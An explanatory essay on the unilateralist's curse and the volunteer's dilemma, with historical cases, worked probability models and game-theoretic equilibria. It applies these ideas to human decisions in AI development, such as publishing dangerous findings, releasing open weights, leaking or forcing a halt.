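# The unilateralist's curse and restraint in drastic solo actions on AI

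## What the unilateralist's curse is

The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. If each acts on their own judgment of whether the step would do good, it will happen more often than it should, even when they all mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) is the standard account. In one of its invented cases, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by emitting sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation studies the question separately. Nineteen decide against it, but one decides that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the global temperature drops by almost a degree.

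Suppose spraying would in fact do more harm than good. No government knows this for certain, so each has to guess, and some will be too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Most will still reach the right answer. But one government can spray without the others' agreement, so the most optimistic one will go ahead even if the other nineteen hold back.

The step has a true value, which is how much better or worse it would leave the world, with good steps above zero and bad ones below. Nobody can observe this value, so each person estimates it, and the error is the gap between the estimate and the truth. Errors are independent if one person's mistake has no bearing on another's, as when one government's scientists overestimate the damage to rainfall and another's underestimate it for unrelated reasons. Suppose the true value is −1 and five people estimate it at −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.2.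 The average is −0.96, close to the true value, and a vote would have rejected the step four to one. But if everyone follows the naive rule of acting whenever their own estimate is positive, the fifth person takes the step anyway.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about why groups of reasonably competent, independent judges tend to be right together. As a group grows, its average estimate gets closer to the truth, while its highest estimate climbs further above it. A few over-cautious people do no damage when a step is worth taking, because somebody else will almost certainly take it, but other people's caution doesn't make up for one person's mistaken optimism.

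### The winner's curse

Economists already knew the pattern from auctions, where they call it the winner's curse. Suppose several oil companies are bidding for the right to drill a tract of seabed. The oil is worth about the same to all of them, but none of them knows how much is there, so each relies on its own geologists. The company with the most optimistic geologists bids highest and wins, and it has probably overpaid. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains that all the other participants, who may include everyone in the world with any interest in the item, thought it was worth less than the winner did.

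The winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse have the same structure, but Bostrom and colleagues say they differ in the goals and the kind of decision involved. A bidder wants something valuable for herself, while a person in a unilateralist situation (one in which any single member of a group can take, or block, a step that affects everyone) wants to do what is best for all. An ordinary auction also nearly always produces a winner, whereas no nation releases aerosols unless at least one estimates that the net benefit is above zero. The losses fall on different people too. A company that overpays for an oil tract loses its own money, which gives it good reason to be more careful next time, but a nation that wrongly cools the planet spreads the harm to the nineteen that declined.

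The curse can arise even when nobody is selfish or biased. In the model, people share the same goal and disagree only about whether the step would achieve it, and each person is as likely to underestimate the step's value as to overestimate it. The group as a whole is still biased, because its behaviour depends on whoever judges the step most favourably.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), separates the effects of selfishness and bias from the curse. A selfish person can go wrong because what suits them differs from what is good for everyone, or because they misjudge even what suits them. An optimist might take a terrible step even without a group. Pessimism works against the curse and could roughly cancel it in some intermediate cases, though Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas suspect such cases are rare. As long as a large enough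 error is possible, adding more people will eventually add someone who makes it. Some steps are so bad that nobody could misjudge them by that much, so the curse matters most for steps that sensible people can disagree about.

### What the argument assumes

The first assumption is that everyone shares an aim, which Bostrom and colleagues call the common good. It includes the wellbeing of everyone who matters morally, and they leave open whether it also includes how fairly that wellbeing is distributed. The assumption matters because the nation that sprays may not have misjudged anything. If it has a hot climate and cares more about its own harvests than about anyone else's, the problem is a conflict of interest, which better estimates would not resolve.

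The model also assumes that the step has the same value whoever takes it. In practice, the value often depends on the actor, because one may be more competent than another or may take the step more safely.

The curse also requires that people judge separately. If all twenty governments rely on the same faulty climate model, they behave more like one judge than like twenty. Adding a twenty-first government that uses the same model barely raises the risk that somebody will act wrongly, but it does nothing to reduce the risk that all of them are wrong together. The 2013 version concedes that in practice people's information will overlap, and that they may not know how many others could act. They may not even know that the others exist, which is one reason the problem is hard to discuss in advance.

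### Rabbits, a bomb and a chain reaction

Bostrom and colleagues offer three historical cases, and each fits these assumptions less neatly than the aerosols do.

The best-known example is the rabbit. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier in the Australian colony of Victoria, had rabbits sent from England so that he could hunt them, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Twenty-four reached Melbourne on Christmas Day. Rabbits then spread across the continent at about 100 kilometres a year, and in fifty years they covered an area thirteen times the size of their native range in Spain and Portugal. They still cost Australian agriculture around $200 million a year. These figures come from *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022), which compared the genes of 187 rabbits from Australasia, Britain,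 France and several domestic breeds. Of the 62 sampled on the Australian mainland, 57 belonged to one closely related group, which the paper traces to Austin's estate.

One man's optimism did enormous damage, but the same study complicates the story as an example of the curse. Historians have counted more than 90 importations of rabbits into mainland Australia before Austin's, and at least 30% of them were reported as releases into the wild. Austin was therefore not the only person willing to act, as Bostrom and colleagues seem to suggest when they write that many people were in a position to introduce wild rabbits. None of the earlier rabbits overran the country. They were mostly domestic animals, some with floppy ears and fancy coats, while Austin's had wild ancestry and coped far better. The value of releasing rabbits therefore did depend on who released them, at least because their rabbits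 differed. Austin's judgment wasn't unusual either. Plenty of earlier settlers had evidently thought a few rabbits would be fine, and decades of harmless releases gave him some reason to agree. Nor was he thinking mainly of the common good. The case still shows that one person was enough to cause the harm, whatever anyone else thought.

The hydrogen bomb case is closer to the curse in its motive. By Bostrom and colleagues' count, four governments knew how the weapon worked in the late 1970s, and all had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* believed that this secrecy left nuclear policy in the hands of a security elite. Their writer, Howard Morland, worked out the mechanism from public sources. The magazine acknowledged that publishing might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to get hydrogen bombs, but argued that breaking the secrecy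 was worth it. The US Department of Energy won a temporary injunction in March 1979, but the article came out that November.

Here somebody did weigh the public benefit against the public harm and chose to publish, while everyone else who held the secret kept it. The others' silence is poor evidence that they thought disclosure would harm humanity, because governments guard weapon designs for their own advantage as well as for the good of the world. Bostrom and colleagues say it is perhaps too soon to judge the outcome. It may remain hard to judge, because a country that had learned something useful from the article would have little reason to announce it, and nobody can easily measure how much the article weakened the habit of secrecy.

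The third case concerns Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised early in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms released spare neutrons. Those neutrons could split more atoms in a chain reaction, causing an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were running similar experiments. He told nobody at first. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he recalls agonising for months before taking his calculations to his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, that August. Wertenstein found no mistake in them. He refused to tell Rotblat what to do, but said he would not work on such a thing himself. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and Rotblat decided that only a British bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. He took the idea to James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, whose Liverpool laboratory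 he was working in.

Bostrom and colleagues overstate Rotblat's role when they conclude that he "unilaterally triggered" the British bomb project. As the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* recounts, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were working on the same question without Rotblat's knowledge, and they concluded in a 1940 memorandum that a super-weapon was likely to be feasible. British scientists set up a committee on the subject in March of that year. Britain would very probably have started the project even if Rotblat had kept silent. The episode still illustrates a unilateralist situation well, because several people held the same dangerous idea and it could stay secret only as long as none of them revealed it.

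Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, and left at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up on theirs. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says he realized almost as soon as he reached Los Alamos that his fear of a German bomb was unfounded. He also came to think that he had underestimated the chance of the United States using the weapon offensively. Both errors made going ahead look better than it was, as the curse would lead one to expect. It is much harder to say whether the world would have been better off if he and everyone else had held back, and his fear was not foolish in the autumn of 1939.

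When an interviewer asked Rotblat in 1989 why he had resigned when others with the same motive had stayed, he replied that a large group will always contain a range of reactions, with somebody at one end of it. His answer is also a fair description of how the curse works.

### Steps that nobody can take back

The clearest similarity between the three cases is that they were irreversible. Once Austin's rabbits were breeding in the wild, or the bomb's mechanism was in print, no later decision could undo it. To control the rabbits, Australians built fences across the country, and in 1950 they released the myxoma virus, which cut rabbit numbers by over 90 per cent, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*. Two years later the surviving rabbits were already evolving resistance.

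Irreversibility makes the curse worse. A person who holds back today can still act next year, but an irreversible action settles the matter for good. The twentieth government needs to be persuaded only once, while the nineteen cautious ones have to keep declining for as long as the technology exists, through every election and bad summer.

Bostrom and colleagues think the same problem affects reversible actions in a milder form. Undoing a mistake takes effort and money, and harm that is hard to see may occur before anyone thinks to reverse the action. People who disagree may also spend years undoing each other's work. Some irreversible actions matter very little, as in another of their examples, where a sports team is planning a surprise party for its coach and one player decides it would be more fun to tell the coach.

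### The decisions at issue in AI

Several decisions in AI development fit this pattern, some more exactly than others. Publishing a dangerous finding is probably the closest match. A researcher who discovers a cheap way to strip the safeguards from AI models may be one of a dozen people who have noticed it, and any one of them can make it public with a single paper. Releasing a model as open weights, which lets anyone download its trained parameters, is similar. The developer cannot recall the copies, and if several developers have models of about the same ability, the least worried of them determines when that ability becomes public.

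Leaking fits too, since any of the many employees with access to a document can hand it to a journalist. Quitting in public fits less well, because the person who resigns bears most of the immediate consequences, and the effect depends heavily on who they are, so its value differs from person to person. A unilateral pause, in which one developer or country stops its most advanced work without waiting for the others, may change very little even though it looks like a drastic solo act, because the others can carry on.

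Forcing a halt is the most extreme of these decisions. An employee might sabotage a training run, or a government might seize a laboratory, believing that the work would otherwise end in catastrophe. Many people could try this, and their estimates of the danger differ widely. The curse makes the most frightened person the most likely to act, whereas with open weights it is the least frightened. Someone who worries about reckless releases therefore has the same reason to worry about reckless attempts to force a halt.

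## How the risk grows with the number of people who could act

The curse gets worse the more easily one person can mistake a bad step for a good one, and the more people could act on that mistake. Bostrom and colleagues combine these two factors in a short formula.

### From one person's mistake to the group's

If the true value of the step is V∗ and a person's error is d, the person's estimate is V∗ + d. F(x) is the probability that the error is x or less.

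Now take a bad step, so that V∗ is below zero. A person who follows the naive rule will act if V∗ + d comes out above zero, and for that the error d has to be bigger than −V∗. If the step is worth −1, for instance, only an error above +1 can make it look good. The probability of such an error is

p = 1 − F(−V∗)

and this is one person's chance of misjudging the step. Each person therefore gets it right with probability 1 − p. If N people could act and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them get it right is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one goes ahead is whatever remains:

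P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of errors lie between −1 and +1. If a step is worth −1, a person alone wrongly takes it 15.9% of the time. The probability that four such people all judge correctly is 0.841^4, or 0.501, so the chance that at least one acts is 49.9%. (Bostrom and colleagues report that the risk passes 50% at four people, but it takes five, which brings it to 57.8%.) The chance rises to 82% with ten people and 97% with twenty, even though each person is as good a judge as the one alone.

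The table gives the chance that at least one person takes a bad step, for steps of different badness.

| People who could act | Step worth −0.5 | Step worth −1 | Step worth −2 | Step worth −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 36.9% | 2.7% |

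A small group is fairly unlikely to take a step worth −3, and it would take about 513 people to raise the chance to 50%. A step worth −0.5 is nearly certain to happen once ten people can take it, but it does less harm. A naive group's average loss is the harm multiplied by the chance that someone acts. For five people, that loss is 0.42 when the step is worth −0.5, 0.58 when it is worth −1, and 0.22 when it is worth −2. They lose most when the harm is about the size of their typical error.

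Values here are measured in standard deviations of people's errors, so a step worth −1 does harm equal to one standard deviation. If people's errors were twice as large, that step would move one column to the left in the table, and at least one of five people would take it 84% of the time. Armstrong argues that judgments about rare disasters are especially likely to be erratic, because there is little data on them, so people have to rely on models, and different models lead to very different views. His example is experiments that give flu viruses new abilities. Viruses escape even from high-security laboratories more often than one would hope, and the rare disaster is an escape with catastrophic results.

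The risk can also be estimated without bell curves by guessing p directly. If each person has a 5% chance of misjudging the step and twenty people could take it, the chance that at least one of them will do so is 64%. With a 1% chance and a hundred people, it is 63%. As a rule of thumb, a group reaches roughly that level once it has 1/p members, and the risk keeps rising as the group grows. In an endnote to the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that P approaches 1 as the group grows, provided a large enough error is possible. This is because if p is above zero, then 1 − p is below 1, and multiplying it by itself enough times brings the product as close to zero as you like.

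Five people who can each act alone rarely miss a good step. One person will wrongly hold back from a step worth +1 in 15.9% of cases, just as often as they would wrongly take one worth −1. For five people to miss it, all five must make that mistake, which has about a one in 10,000 chance. Even if the step is worth only +0.1, they miss it just 2% of the time. Under unilateral blocking, where one refusal stops a step that needs everyone, the error rates for good and bad steps swap. Five people who can each veto a step worth +1 will block it 57.8% of the time.

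Only strong pessimism would cancel the curse. Five people would need to underestimate the value of the −1 step by 0.83 on average for the group to take it no more often than one unbiased person would, and a larger group would need to be even more pessimistic.

P is the chance that somebody acts. It equals the chance of harm only if nothing can prevent the harm after the act, so the formula fits best where there are no later checks. Armstrong's counterexample is a researcher whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, even though the many others running similar searches seem to make this a case for caution, because drug development has many later stages meant to catch dangerous side effects.

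### When people make the same mistakes

Multiplying 1 − p by itself is valid only if the errors are independent. If five people make the same error, like the governments that shared a climate model, the risk is 15.9%, as it would be for one person.

In most real groups, people's errors are partly shared, so the risk that at least one of five people takes a step worth −1 lies between 15.9% (fully shared errors) and 57.8% (independent errors). It could be higher only if their errors tended to run in opposite directions, which would be unusual. If any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, at least one person takes the step about 41% of the time in a group of five and about 65% in a group of twenty, compared with 97% for twenty people with independent errors. Partly shared errors slow the growth of the risk but don't stop it, because each added person still makes some errors that the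 others don't.

When everyone makes the same error, the group also loses its protection against missing good steps. Five people with identical errors fail to take a step worth +1 in 15.9% of cases, while five people with independent errors would almost never miss it. People with identical errors also can't correct each other by talking, because their judgments are the same. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) build this into Condorcet's jury theorem by making every vote depend on one shared body of evidence, so adding jurors doesn't help if that evidence is misleading.

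So N should be closer to the number of independent judgments than the number of people. Twelve engineers who have all read the same internal safety report on a model count as fewer than twelve. It is hard to say how many fewer, and someone in the group may be badly placed to judge.

### How much more to ask of an estimate

One remedy is for everybody to demand more than a merely positive estimate. Bostrom and colleagues work out how much more for people who cannot talk to each other. They assume that the true values of possible steps also follow a bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so that bad steps are as common as good ones. Everyone picks the same threshold T and acts only if their own estimate is above it. The best T is the one that gives the highest average of

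V∗ × (1 − F(T − V∗)^N)

over all the values V∗ might have. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of the N estimates exceeds T.

The best threshold is zero for one person, so someone who really is the only one able to act does nothing wrong by following the naive rule. The best threshold rises to 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

These numbers come from considering the decisive case, in which your choice settles the outcome because nobody else has acted or will act. Take two people, one of whom estimates the value of the step at exactly 0.54. Half of the spread in estimates is error, so she should halve her own to 0.27, which still favors acting. But her choice matters only if the other person isn't going to act, which means that his estimate was below 0.54. This is mild evidence against the step, and it lowers her estimate from 0.27 to zero. With four people, an estimate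 of 1 falls to 0.5 after the same discount, and then to zero because the other three estimates must all have been below 1.

Correcting for the curse by using a threshold of 1 lowers the chance that at least one of four people takes a step worth −1 from 49.9% to 8.8%. It also makes them more likely to miss good steps: the chance that none of them takes a step worth +1 rises from under 0.1% to 6.3%, and for a step worth +0.5 it rises from about 1% to 23%. Missing some modestly good steps is a sensible tradeoff as long as the assumptions hold.

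Those assumptions are strong. Everyone has to know the distributions of true values and errors, how many other people could act, that the errors are independent, and that the others are using the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues concede that real people start from different beliefs, have overlapping information and are unsure how many others there are. Including all of this would make the model far more complicated. They also doubt that people can often express the value of a step as a single number.

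Still, the direction of the adjustment is often clear even when its size isn't:

- If most of the steps that come up are bad, with an average value of −1 instead of zero, even a person alone should hold out for an estimate of 1.
- If everybody has the same information and makes the same errors, the threshold drops back to zero, because the others' silence tells you nothing you didn't know.
- If the other three in a group of four follow the naive rule, you should hold out for more than 1. Silence from people who would act on any positive estimate is worse news than silence from people who are waiting for a high one.

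In that last case, how cautious each person should be depends on how cautious the others are, which makes it a problem for game theory.

### What rational people would do

Game theorists had already encountered this problem in juries. In *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1999) imagine three jurors who can convict only by a unanimous vote. Each has a private piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time and wants to convict only if the defendant is at least 70% likely to be guilty. The question is how a juror whose evidence points to innocence should vote.

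Her vote changes the verdict only if the other two vote to convict. If they vote according to their evidence, both must have seen signs of guilt. Two of the three pieces of evidence then point to guilt, which makes guilt 80% likely. She should therefore vote to convict, against her own evidence.

A unanimous jury is a case of unilateral blocking, since any juror can stop a conviction. The unilateralist's curse is the reverse case, in which inaction needs everyone's agreement. Suppose any of fifteen people could take a step that is equally likely to be good or bad, with as much to gain as to lose. Each has a private signal about whether it is good, and the signal is right 75% of the time. If everyone follows the naive rule, anyone with a favourable signal acts.

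A person with a favourable signal might then reason as follows. My choice matters only if none of the other fourteen acts. If they are all following their signals, that means all fourteen signals were unfavourable. With signals this accurate, each unfavourable one triples the odds against the step. My favourable signal cancels one of them, leaving thirteen, so the odds that the step is bad are more than 1.5 million to one, and I should do nothing.

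Everyone following their own signal is therefore not an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. The same is true in this example for any group of three or more. Everyone staying silent whatever they see isn't an equilibrium either, because the others' silence would then carry no information, and a signal that is right 75% of the time would be a good enough reason to act.

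The solution lies in between. Each person with a favourable signal acts with some probability a, and everyone else holds back. The right a makes the decisive case an exact toss-up:

3 × [(1 − 0.75a) / (1 − 0.25a)]^14 = 1

The 3 is the odds in favour of the step from your own signal. The fraction is the probability that one other person stays silent if the step is good, divided by the probability that they stay silent if it is bad, and there are fourteen others. Solving for a gives about 0.15, so each person who thinks the step is good should take it about 15% of the time. The figure is 70% with three people, 43% with five, and about 2% with a hundred.

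Rolling dice over an irreversible decision keeps fifteen people who can't talk to each other from all acting on the same weak evidence. Bostrom and colleagues' 2013 version has a similar example with red and green lights, and they observe in an endnote that the probability of acting on a green light should fall as the group grows. Armstrong (2012) proves the general result in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*. If people have the same aims and the same kind of information but cannot communicate, the best strategy they can all share is always an equilibrium. He also proves that if the strategy involves chance, any one person can change their own odds of acting without making the expected result worse. In the example, this is because acting has an expected value of exactly zero when that person's choice decides the outcome. But if all fifteen always acted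 on a favourable signal, they would be following the naive rule again.

Waiting to see what others do may not change the reasoning much. Feddersen and Pesendorfer report that jurors who vote one after another may behave as they would if they all voted at once. A later juror who asks what must be true for her vote to matter has already taken the earlier votes into account.

### How well careful people do

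If all fifteen follow the naive rule, they take a bad step 99% of the time and miss a good one about once in a billion. In the equilibrium they take a bad step 43% of the time and miss a good one 18% of the time. As the group grows without limit, these figures settle at about 42% and 19%, so the risk of a bad step doesn't climb towards certainty as it does under the naive rule.

But 42% is still a very high rate. One person deciding alone on a signal like this would be wrong 25% of the time, whether the step was good or bad. Averaged over good and bad steps, fifteen careful people are wrong about 30% of the time, so they do worse than one of them would alone. Armstrong suggests that people could plausibly do better if they had different roles, and here they would do better if fourteen of them stood aside. They would do far better by pooling what they know, since a majority vote would be wrong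 less than 2% of the time.

The 42% and 19% also depend on how crude the signals are. In this example a person sees only "good" or "bad" and can never be more than 75% sure. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, let the strength of the evidence vary by degrees, so jurors no longer need dice to decide. Each juror votes to convict if the evidence of guilt is above a cutoff, the same kind of rule as Bostrom and colleagues' threshold. They find that large juries that must be unanimous keep making mistakes if no juror can ever be arbitrarily sure of guilt or of innocence. In a revised version, Duggan and Martinelli (1999) show that without such a limit the mistakes may disappear as the jury grows.

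Having more people who could act can help when their errors follow a bell curve, even if they never speak to each other. Suppose a step is worth either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and fifteen people each estimate its value with normal errors of standard deviation 1. The best shared threshold is about 1.76, meaning that each person acts only if their estimate is higher than that. The group then takes a bad step about 4% of the time and misses a good one about 2% of the time, while a person alone would be wrong 16% of the time either way. The group does better because only someone with a very favourable estimate goes ahead, and a bad step rarely produces one.

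This result depends entirely on the shape of the bell curve far from the middle. A person whose estimate is far above everyone else's may have noticed something they all missed, or may have made an enormous mistake. Under a bell curve, enormous mistakes are so rare that the first explanation is more likely. In real life they are probably a good deal more common, especially for steps that nobody has tried before. If so, a very high estimate is much weaker evidence that the step is good. I think a careful group's real performance would fall somewhere between the 4% and the 43%, but I'm not very confident about where.

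### Who the curse afflicts

The full curse, in which the risk approaches certainty as the group grows, affects people who act on their own estimates without considering why the others haven't acted. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational people could manage the curse even without communicating, but they doubt that real people are rational enough. That is a psychological question, which the mathematics can't settle. The jury models also assume that everyone wants the same thing. Feddersen and Pesendorfer note that jurors can escape the problem by sharing what they know before voting, provided their preferences are similar enough.

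A group can still face a high risk when most of its members show restraint. Suppose twenty people could take a step worth −1, and fifteen of them understand the curse and never act. If the other five follow the naive rule, there is still a 57.8% chance that at least one of them takes the step. N in the formula should count only the people who would act on their own estimates, so each person who learns to be careful lowers it by only one.

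## Telling the curse from the volunteer's dilemma

Holding back can be a mistake too. When a traffic signal breaks on a busy road, every driver who passes wants someone to report it, but calling the authorities is a nuisance and hundreds of other people could do it. Each driver is therefore tempted to leave it to someone else, and if they all do, nobody reports the signal. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) use this example in *Let Me, or Let George?* to introduce the volunteer's dilemma, a situation in which one person must take on a burden for everyone to benefit, and each hopes another will.

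Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled the problem as a game in which N players choose at the same time and can't communicate. If at least one player acts, everyone gets a benefit U, and each player who acts incurs a cost K. If nobody acts, everyone gets nothing. K is smaller than U, so a player would act if sure that nobody else would, but not if sure that somebody else would.

### The chance that nobody acts

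The players are all in the same position, so consider an equilibrium in which each of them holds back with the same probability, q. Acting brings U − K for certain. Holding back brings U if at least one of the other N − 1 players acts, which happens with probability 1 − q^(N−1), and otherwise brings nothing. If acting were the better choice, everyone would act, and each would wish they had left it to the others. If holding back were better, nobody would act, and each would wish they had. So the two choices must be worth the same:

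U − K = U × (1 − q^(N−1))

This simplifies to q^(N−1) = K/U, and therefore

q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1))

Nobody acts if all N players hold back, which has probability q^N, or

(K/U)^(N/(N−1))

Suppose acting costs a fifth of what each person gains, so K/U is 0.2. A person alone always acts. With two people, each acts 80% of the time, and the chance that neither does is 4%. With five, each acts 33% of the time, and the chance that nobody does is 13%. With ten, each acts 16% of the time, and the chance that nobody does is 17%.

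A bigger group fails more often, even though it needs only one volunteer. A player is indifferent between acting and holding back only if the chance that all the others will hold back is exactly K/U, here 20%. If that chance were higher, the player would do better to act, and if it were lower, to hold back. So the others all hold back 20% of the time however many of them there are, and the group fails only if the player holds back too. In a very large group each player's chance of acting is close to zero, so the failure rate is close to 20%.

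Diekmann also remarks that each player can expect only U − K in this equilibrium, the same as if they always paid the cost. If the benefit to each player is €10 and the cost of acting is €2, ten players can expect €80 between them. They would have €98 if they could agree on one person to act.

### What groups do in experiments

The equation predicts that in a larger group, each member is less likely to act and the group is more likely to fail. Experiments offer good support for the first prediction but mostly contradict the second.

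Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had groups of two to twelve people play the game for money over 20 rounds. People volunteered less often in larger groups, but larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer at all. Goeree and colleagues can account for this by assuming that people don't always choose what is best for them. A larger group has more people who might volunteer against their own interest, and one volunteer is enough. The unilateralist's curse also depends on one unusual person, but in the volunteer's dilemma that person's action benefits everyone.

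Kopányi-Peuker (2018) tested much larger groups in *Yes, I'll do it*. She had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once. The benefit was €10 each, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. The table compares her results with the figures from the equation.

| People in group | Cost | Share who volunteered | Share by the equation | Groups with a volunteer | Share by the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
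| 3 | €5 | 31% | 29% | 67% of 33 | 65% |
| 3 | €8 | 20% | 11% | 41% of 32 | 28% |
| 15 | €5 | 20% | 5% | all 6 | 52% |
| 15 | €8 | 11% | 2% | all 6 | 21% |
| 39 | €5 | 23% | 2% | the only one | 51% |
| 39 | €8 | 23% | 1% | the only one | 20% |
| 103 | €5 | 21% | 1% | the only one | 50% |
| 92 | €8 | 18% | 0.2% | the only one | 20% |

The largest sizes had only one group each, but their success was not luck. If 20% of people volunteer, a group of 39 will almost never lack a volunteer. The six groups of 15 that faced the higher cost were somewhat lucky, because if 11% of people volunteer, about one such group in six will have no volunteer.

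Team size made even less difference in a real job. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, paid more than 2,000 online workers to rate internet comments for hate speech. They then asked for one volunteer per team to rate another batch, with a €0.90 bonus for the whole team if anybody did. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. The extra work was a burden, since only 27% of workers in a separate condition agreed to do it without a bonus. Workers who thought a teammate would probably volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of free-riding. But team size did make a difference in a further experiment, when Hillenbrand and colleagues told workers that the extra ratings served no purpose beyond the money.

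Large groups probably do well partly because people differ in how readily they volunteer. In Bergstrom and colleagues' experiment, everyone in a group received $10 except one unlucky member, and any of the others could give up $1 or $4 to help. Between 15% and 36% of people volunteered at the first possible moment, even though someone else might have done so if they had waited. If 15% of people volunteer this readily, a group of twenty has only a 4% chance of containing none of them.

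In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade (2020) reports an experiment in which one person steadily lost money until a bystander paid to stop the loss. A lone bystander usually helped at once, while people in groups of two or four waited, hoping someone else would pay. About 30% of people never helped. Victims still got help sooner and more often when there were more bystanders, because a larger group was less likely to consist entirely of people who never help.

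These results are reassuring about small favours. Raising the cost from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the share of Bergstrom and colleagues' subjects who wouldn't help even when nobody else could, from about 20% to about 40%. A person who might lose a career by speaking up has far more to lose than anyone in these experiments, and a far smaller share of people may be willing to do it. The players also knew exactly what their action would achieve. Outside the laboratory, people who see others doing nothing may conclude that nothing needs doing, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

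### What other people's silence means

In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone knows that the step is good, and the only doubt is who will pay for it. In a unilateralist situation the doubt is whether the step is good at all. Adding people to a unilateralist situation makes a bad step more likely, whereas adding people to a volunteer's dilemma may make a good step less likely, though the experiments suggest that it often doesn't. (Unilateral blocking also leads to too little action, but the cause there is one person's pessimism.)

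The two problems call for opposite responses when nobody else has acted. In a unilateralist situation, the others' inaction is evidence that they think the step is harmful, which should lower your own estimate of its value. In a volunteer's dilemma, they may fully agree with you about the step but be waiting for you to take on the burden. Someone who mistakes a volunteer's dilemma for a unilateralist situation will decide not to make a phone call that everyone wants her to make.

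Many real decisions involve both problems, such as whether to give a warning that could get you fired and might do more harm than good. Suppose ten employees each have a private signal about whether a public warning would help, and the signal is right 75% of the time. One of them has a favourable signal and notices that the other nine have said nothing. If speaking up carried no personal risk and they all followed their signals, the odds would be 6,561 to 1 against the warning, by the same reasoning as in the fifteen-person example. But suppose speaking up would probably get them fired, so even someone with a favourable signal would do it only one time in ten. Then most people would stay silent whether or not the warning would help, and the odds would be almost 2 to 1 in its favour.

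A personal loss from acting also protects against bad steps, because it raises the benefit people must see before they act. If four people would each act only when the benefit they saw exceeded a personal loss of 1, that loss would already have the same effect as the threshold that corrects for the curse. They would also miss good steps just as often as under that threshold, and more often if they hoped someone else would act instead. A group that already faces heavy losses for acting therefore needs less additional caution than the formula for the curse alone suggests.

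Even a step that requires no sacrifice can bring blame if it goes wrong. *It Only Takes One*, a 2024 paper on eight experiments with 1,518 people, found that participants sometimes declined a step that looked desirable because they wanted to avoid sole responsibility for an unexpectedly bad result. But they also often imposed an outcome on others when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though somebody else might have known more. This second tendency was usually stronger, so overall they acted too often.

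### Four questions to ask

Four questions usually show which problem somebody is facing.

1. Could the step do more harm than good? A useful test is to imagine hearing that somebody else had already taken it. If everyone who understands it would be relieved, it is a volunteer's dilemma. If some of them would be alarmed, the curse is a danger.
2. Who bears the cost? People do too little when they pay and everyone else benefits, and too much when others pay for their mistakes. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, notes that letting people act alone can be a good thing overall in the first case.
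3. Can anyone undo it? The essay makes a similar allowance for steps whose harms are minor and easy to reverse. The question applies to waiting as well, since the victims in Campos-Mercade's experiment could not get back the money they lost while bystanders hesitated.
4. Do others know what you know? If nobody else does, you have no crowd to correct for and nobody to leave the job to. If others do know and have done nothing, find out whether they object to the step or are only put off by the cost.

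The same discovery can raise both problems. Suppose several researchers notice a flaw in an AI model's safeguards. Hardly anyone would object to a private report to the developer, and writing one takes an afternoon, so the danger is that each researcher assumes another has sent one. Posting the method online could help people misuse the model and could not be undone, and the harm would fall mostly on others. The researchers should worry about too little action on the private report and too much on the public post.

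### Where the curse matters most

Armstrong accepts the theory of the curse but doubts that it matters everywhere. He argues that societies have built institutions that tolerate individual mistakes or even make use of them. Most new businesses fail, so an entrepreneur who rates an idea more highly than everyone else does is probably wrong, but a market economy still needs people to try. The second of the four questions helps explain why, since a founder bears much of the loss if the idea fails, while the public shares the benefit if it works. Armstrong also thinks a single city is very unlikely to attempt geoengineering over the rest of the world's objections, since countries are used to negotiating such things.

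He expects the curse to matter in three kinds of case. The first is tail risks, or small chances of extreme harm. When critics challenged the flu virus experiments, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on colleagues with similar priorities, methods designed for ordinary research. The second is weakly regulated areas, such as petrol in the 1920s, when no government was equipped to catch the harm from adding lead. The third is new technologies, which governments seldom regulate in advance.

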